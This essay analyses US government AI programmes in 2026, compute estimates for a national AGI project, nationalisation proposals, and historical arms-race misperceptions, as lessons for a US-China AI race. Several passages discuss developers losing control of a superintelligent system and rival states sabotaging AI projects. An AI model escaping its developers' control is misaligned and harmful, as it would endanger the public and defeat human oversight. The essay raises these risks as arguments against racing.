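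The mission as a whole has more money than that. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion, and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models. Still, Gil says a lack of funds is limiting the mission's impact. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, mainly to set up AI supercomputers, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work. At the data-centre prices used earlier, $1.2 billion would buy about 29,000 H100s, and $468 million about 11,000.

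Genesis has also had to compete with other research for funding. The same White House budget proposed cutting the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13% and the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, by 55%, according to *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

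In April the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said it was hard to define how much money the mission needed. The bomb project's needs were also hard to define, but Groves could keep spending as the estimates rose, whereas Gil has to give demonstrations to Congress and ask for more money.

After a year, the department had mostly prepared for research. It had unveiled the platform, chosen its teams and made hundreds of datasets ready for AI programs. About 70 organisations had joined its consortium. Most teams learned of their selection only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge their science.

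### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is a committee, though its name suggests a crash programme more than Genesis's does. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The name is misleading because Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The term therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as any future machine that outperforms people. A Chinese analyst who took the name literally would make much the same mistake as an American who reads every use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "AGI".

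The Force's vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Outside participants include the investor David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

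Its main task is to write a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements. Officials say it will leave companies mainly responsible for managing risk. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory, and none of these accounts mentions a budget. But it has a competitive purpose, since Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high".

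The next step after the announcement also concerned coordination. In a memorandum dated 13 October and made public in November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to organise investigations and court cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group.

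A committee could still lead to something larger, since Roosevelt's first response to Einstein's letter was also a committee. Clayton's group could recommend a national project in February, and its charter allows Trump to extend its work or transfer it to an agency.

| Feature | Companies' AI spending | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined product | No: many competing models and services | Partly: a scientific platform with many uses | No: a report and advice |
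| One authority | No | Partly: Gil directs it, but about 15 agencies contribute | No: Clayton coordinates |
| Concentrated resources | Partly: enormous sums, but divided | No: modest sums over 297 projects | No published budget |
| Priority over other claims | No: companies outbid one another | Weak: Congress refused the main request | None known |
| Secrecy | Partly: secret methods, products on sale | Partly: some classified work on nuclear weapons | Little |
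| Aim of beating a rival | Yes, but mostly each other | Yes: China, alongside better science | Yes: foreign adversaries |

Genesis is the closest of the three to a crash programme because it has a director and a platform to deliver, but it still resembles American energy research after 1973 more than the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal would concentrate far more computing power, but Congress seems unlikely to pay for most of it.

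### Epoch's model of a true national project

Neither government effort shows how much the United States could build if it committed fully to one. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3.

Berg and Ho reached it in two ways. The first assumes a budget equal to NASA's peak share of GDP in the Apollo years, about $244 billion a year, for three years, with 80% spent on hardware. They assumed that each dollar would buy 30% more computing every year. The chips would then train one model for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles that speed. This comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Spending the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would give half as much.

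The second route starts with chip sales. The project would have 27 million H100-equivalents if Nvidia's revenue kept growing on trend and the United States kept its share of the world's AI compute. Berg and Ho calculate that these chips could do 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the first route's speed assumptions, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁹, so the two methods may agree better than the published figures suggest.

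The electricity estimate looks like the weakest part of the model. Berg and Ho assume that an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 27 million would need 38 gigawatts. They expect chips to become 40% more energy-efficient each year, which would halve that in two years. They then seem to reach 7.4 gigawatts by assuming 40% utilisation. But a chip doing 40% of its theoretical maximum work can still draw most of its full power. Without the utilisation adjustment, the project would need about 19 gigawatts.

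Figures for existing chips also point to a higher power requirement. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that this much compute needs over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts, though newer chips should be somewhat more efficient. Berg and Ho relied on 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, so a project that needed twice as much would have to take power from other users or train across several regions.

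Berg and Ho acknowledge other problems. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut off many of the project's chips. Buying chips on this scale would raise their price. Developers also have to run a series of smaller experiments before they risk a huge training run, and extra money cannot make all the experiments happen at once.

### What the companies have overtaken

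Some of what the model treated as a national effort has since happened without one.

| Measure | Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | Companies so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | 0.4–0.8% of US GDP | About 0.8% in early 2026 |
| H100-equivalents | 27 million under one authority | About 14 million among five owners at the end of 2025 |
| Power | 7.4 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
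| Largest single site | Up to 27 million H100-equivalents | About 1.4 million planned at Colossus 2 |

Private investment has already reached the higher of the two budgets. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the five largest owners' holdings kept growing at that rate, they passed 27 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026, though some of those chips are outside the United States. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027, above the model's figure for the entire national project.

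The companies are much further behind in concentrating their computing power. OpenAI spreads its computing across many sites and uses much of it to answer customers' questions. Even the planned Colossus 2 would have a twentieth of the chips in Berg and Ho's project. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a single site would take about two and a half years to grow from 1.4 million chips to 27 million. Outsiders have little data on how much compute companies have used to train their best models since early 2025, so the 500-fold comparison with Grok 3 is probably out of date.

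Pooling the chips is therefore the main thing a national project could still add. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If the five companies owned 71% of those, they had about 11 million running, more than six times as many as OpenAI used. In 100 days these could in principle have done 40% of the work in Berg and Ho's training run, two years ahead of schedule. But besides money, the government would have needed the authority to override the owners and take the chips from cloud customers, advertisers and competing laboratories. It would then have had to make hundreds of scattered buildings work as one machine.

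### Whether the government should own or merge the laboratories

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious topic in Washington in 2026, but the main proposals would give the government little control. In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). When *TIME* later asked him about the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, he answered "I might". The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and got no board seat. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. A stake on terms like Intel's would bring in money if the company prospered, but it would not let officials choose what the company trains or who uses its chips.

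Even a small stake creates a conflict of interest. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash warns that a government that is a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once might be reluctant to enforce safety rules that lower the value of its shares. Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights, which would make ownership even less useful for running a crash programme.

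The argument for full nationalisation is mostly about danger. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The argument is most persuasive for models that can break into important computer networks or help design weapons, since a private owner may profit from selling a model that harms other people. But the government could forbid such sales without owning the company. Nationalisation would also put the most capable models directly under the president, who could use them against political opponents as well as foreign enemies.

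R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always in the name of aims such as safety, security and jobs. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. After 1945 the United States kept nuclear materials in government hands for nearly two decades, and few people now think that private companies should have been free to sell them.

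Merging the laboratories would do more than nationalisation alone, because one organisation could pool their chips, guard fewer sites, and hold back a dangerous model without worrying that an American competitor would release one first. However, the laboratories now test different ideas, and a single director might back the wrong one. Groves avoided that by paying for several methods at once, but a director of AGI research would find it harder to tell which was closest to success.

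Cost would be another obstacle, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, so buying it alone could cost more than eleven times the $122 billion that a Manhattan-scale project would spend in its peak year. Researchers could also resign, and many are rich enough to do so.

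Some people suspect the companies of wanting a government takeover. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, says the companies talk about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that neither Dario Amodei nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for nationalisation. Both want more regulation, which would leave their companies in private hands.

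A government in a hurry would probably start with contracts and compulsory orders for computing time, which could give it much of the benefit of a merger without buying anyone's shares. The Manhattan Project worked this way too. DuPont remained a private company while it built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

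## Whether believing in a race can start one

A government that starts a crash programme to beat a rival who has none may give that rival a reason to start one. The rival notices the effort, concludes that the technology is decisive, and tries to catch up. People who make this argument say that, even if AI matters a great deal to armed forces, a race can begin with the mistaken belief that a rival is already racing. Their main example is the Manhattan Project.

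### The German bomb

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before he expected American bombs to be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as clever as his own colleagues. The warning also supported his case for speeding up his own project.

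The assumption was reasonable at the time. Germans had discovered fission, and according to HistoryNet they had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. When the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

But that same month Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, concluded that an atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and he backed the V-2 rocket instead. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, against 2 billion marks for the V-2. Electricity alone for the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly twice Germany's nuclear budget.

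Historians still argue about how hard the German physicists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they did as much as they could with the people and materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that a bomb programme never started, and that nobody asked the physicists for the analysis a decision would have required. Both sides agree that Germany made no industrial effort. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out project by about mid-1940, so Compton's fear had some basis.

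### What Alsos found, and why the project continued

In late 1943 the Allies created the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies through Europe looking for German nuclear work. In Italy two physicists told the mission that a German bomb would probably take at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had given several leading scientists university posts. The scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found their papers. He also had laboratories inspected and river water tested for radioactivity, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

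The following spring Alsos dismantled a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction, at Haigerloch in southern Germany. The Allies then held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists' reactions to the news of Hiroshima showed how little they understood about atomic bombs.

British intelligence had reached much the same conclusion by the end of 1943. It had a source in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. In January 1944 Groves answered that he could not treat such indirect evidence as final, because Germany still had uranium and its scientists had shown an early interest. He was right that failing to see a programme does not prove there isn't one, but his project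 spent over 40% of its total cost that year.

By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was speaking to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. The work continued because the United States was still fighting Japan, and because officials had committed enormous sums to a weapon that was nearly ready. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late that year, after learning that Germany had no bomb to deter. No other scientist there is known to have resigned for that reason. Rotblat later recalled Groves saying that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

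The Manhattan Project helped to start a nuclear race with the Soviet Union rather than with Germany. German intelligence seems to have been unaware of the scale of the American work, so it could not provoke a German response. Soviet spies did report on it. Stalin approved a small effort during the war and turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He would probably have wanted a bomb eventually, but the American success made it urgent.

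The comparison with AI is imperfect. In 1942 the United States was at war with Germany and could not ask German scientists what they were doing, whereas Chinese companies now publish many of their models. A modern American project would also be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was, so China would have more chance to react to it.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that the United States could soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles by about 1960 or 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

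American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and in September 1961 intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled that the Soviet Union actually had four missiles, all at one site, and the United States about forty. The United States kept building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. As in 1944, better intelligence came too late to stop a programme that already had contracts, supporters and a place in military plans.

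Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union really was developing the weapon, but American analysts were wrong about how many missiles it had chosen to build. Khrushchev had not ordered a crash build-up. His successors did build a very large force, partly because the American build-up had put the Soviet Union further behind. An analyst of Chinese AI could make the same mistake by treating what China could do with its chips and engineers as evidence of what it has decided to do.

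### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. The ministry set up a central institute under one director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, and borrowed engineers from the big electronics companies. They designed machines in which many processors worked through chains of logical rules at the same time. The project cost about $400 million over the decade, a modest sum for a national effort.

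Many Americans feared that Japan would do to their computer industry what it had done to their carmakers. Rival American companies formed a joint research organisation in Texas, and Congress relaxed competition law to make such cooperation easier. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent roughly $1 billion over the next decade. Its planned products included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. Britain and the European Community started programmes of their own.

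Fuchi's engineers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was little demand for specialised ones. Rules written as logic were also poorly suited to the vagueness of everyday language. The American programme missed its most ambitious targets too, though it helped advance parallel computing.

Japan was an ally, and its project was public and mainly commercial, so the case shows little about secret military programmes. DARPA's managers already wanted more money for computing, and Japan's project gave them a good argument in Congress. Americans overrated the method Japan had chosen. Even if analysts found a well-funded Chinese institute with orders to build AGI, they would still have to judge whether its approach was likely to work.

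### Two hidden programmes that were real

Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals' progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test took place eight weeks after that estimate. If the American government had held back because it believed Stalin was years away from a bomb, it would have been caught off guard.

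The United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other over biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders, who partly believed that the Americans were cheating, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Americans had in fact stopped, and for years they did not know how large the Soviet programme was.

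### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then describe three dangers for a country that races.

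One danger is war. If a rival believes that an American project will soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it has reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a limited strike or a cyberattack. Good security makes an attack more attractive, because the rival can no longer keep up by stealing the work. A country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, knew nothing of the project, or thought they were likely to win. In the last case, the race would be so close that slowing down for safety would risk losing it.

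The developers could also lose control of the system, which would be catastrophic if it could defeat any army. Only very rapid progress would produce such a large lead, and that would leave little time to test safeguards. Finally, whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's courts and parliament as easily as a foreign army.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Many supporters of racing instead assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows one state's pay-offs in both games. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to explain a view it rejects.

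| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is always better.

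The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the two sides disagree about how much winning alone is worth. In the trust dilemma, it is worth much less than mutual restraint, because the winner still risks war, loss of control and tyranny. A president who trusted the engineers to control the AI might well prefer winning to mutual restraint.

A state that fears losing control of its own AI can still go ahead if it fears a rival's project more. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control, but sees a 20% chance of a Chinese project if it stops. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. Better information about China could change that decision without any progress in AI safety.

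Katzke and Futerman think an agreement is feasible because inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies train their most capable models in the same kinds of data centre that serve customers. They argue more convincingly that verification need not be perfect, because a state can accept some risk of being cheated if mutual restraint is worth much more than racing.

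The value of winning also depends on how long a lead lasts. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three. A lead that short gives the winner little time to use it, but it also means a leader who paused might soon fall behind.

### Sabotage and provocation

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, also opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that a bid for exclusive control could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual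 assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects the other to wreck its project.

For the threat of sabotage to work, a rival must be able to see the project and damage it badly enough to matter, without starting a war it would regret more than the project's success. That is plausible for a single huge data centre, but less so for work spread over dozens of sites or a model whose weights are already stored in several places. The threat also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that misread an ordinary company's expansion as a secret bid for dominance might attack it.

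Wang's part in the paper is a little surprising because, according to Transformer, he had told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions are compatible, since a country can want to lead in AI without trying to monopolise superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University goes further and calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other and using fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

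A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and several Chinese firms say they want AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that a leader might at some point be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. His case is mainly about what China is doing now, so a change in Chinese policy could overturn it.

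There is little evidence that American talk of a race changes Chinese behaviour. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China asking what might make its leaders take AGI more seriously. Most people said they didn't know, but one suggestion was a prominent American state project, especially one that openly aimed at dominance. Transformer describes a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the US government published an AI plan that opened with the announcement of a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

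These are a few conversations, and the people involved do not make Chinese policy. Beijing's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos is better evidence, because officials pushed Chinese companies to match it. The episode supports the idea that one side's progress can speed up the other's. But Mythos was a private company's model, which suggests that Washington could provoke China without starting a state project.

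### The costs of the two errors

Supporters of a race can reply that wrongly holding back might be the worse mistake, because an unnecessary project wastes money and takes risks, whereas a country that fails to recognise a real race might lose its independence. They can also cite CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development*, which says that China's test of an alternative route to AGI has drawn no attention abroad. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says that China's strength lies in developing talent and funding research steadily. If that is right, China might not need a crash programme.

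The comparison depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash programme against a rival who has none does a country 10 units of harm, counting money spent and safety neglected. If both countries have crash programmes, the harm to it is 40 units, because the risks of war and accidents are higher. The table shows how likely a secret rival programme must be for racing to do less harm on average than holding back.

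| Cost of holding back while a rival secretly races | Threshold if racing never provokes a rival | Threshold if racing provokes one half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 71% |
| 100 | 14% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.5% |

In the middle row, the risk of provocation doubles the evidence a government should demand before it races. The top row fits the view that rivals can catch up after a late start, in which case a government should race only if a secret programme is more likely than not. If the loser is expected to be at the winner's mercy, the bottom row applies, and even a slight suspicion of such a programme is enough reason to race. The risk of provocation hardly changes that threshold, so the argument over how decisive AI will be matters more than the one over who started the race.

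The bottom row fits 1942 fairly well. It would have been a disaster if only Hitler had atomic bombs, and the Americans could not rule that out, so starting the Manhattan Project was a sensible decision based on a false belief. By late 1944 the chance of a German bomb was tiny and the same argument no longer worked. A false alarm can also have consequences beyond the money spent on it, since nuclear weapons remained after the German threat ended.

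Governments have options other than a full race or doing nothing. They can protect model weights from theft, spend more on monitoring the rival, and prepare to pool computing power if they find that it has a crash programme. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can also keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Preparation reduces the harm if a government has misjudged its rival, but a delay of a few months could still be serious if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

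### What the US-China dialogue could reveal

When Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* called these the two countries' first dedicated talks on AI, though their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

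The difference in names is a good reason to begin by defining terms. American officials could explain what the Super Intelligence Force does, and Chinese officials could explain what they mean by *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Chinese officials could also say whether anyone in Beijing has the power to take chips from one company and give them to another.

A state's denial would do little to reassure its rivals, because a state with a secret programme would also deny it. It would be more useful to share information that the other side can check, such as the location and power supply of the largest data centres, or advance notice of the biggest training runs. Satellites could confirm some of this. In 1961 a rough count of missile sites was enough to end fears of a missile gap, and a rough count of large computing clusters might do the same for exaggerated fears about AI.

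Each side would worry about revealing too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often reveal other military secrets. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. A weaker state may not want its rival to know how weak it is. In October 1961 an American official publicly revealed that Washington knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness.

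The incident channel has a more modest purpose, but it could prevent a dangerous misreading. If AI software attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the attack was a crime, an accident or the start of a war. American officials could tell Beijing what they knew and shut down the servers. The shutdown would be better evidence of their intentions than a statement.

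Each side might realistically use the talks to find out whether the other had begun to pull its best researchers and most of its chips into one project, but neither could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips or a small team inside a large company. They would have to keep asking, since either government could start pooling existing data centres within months.
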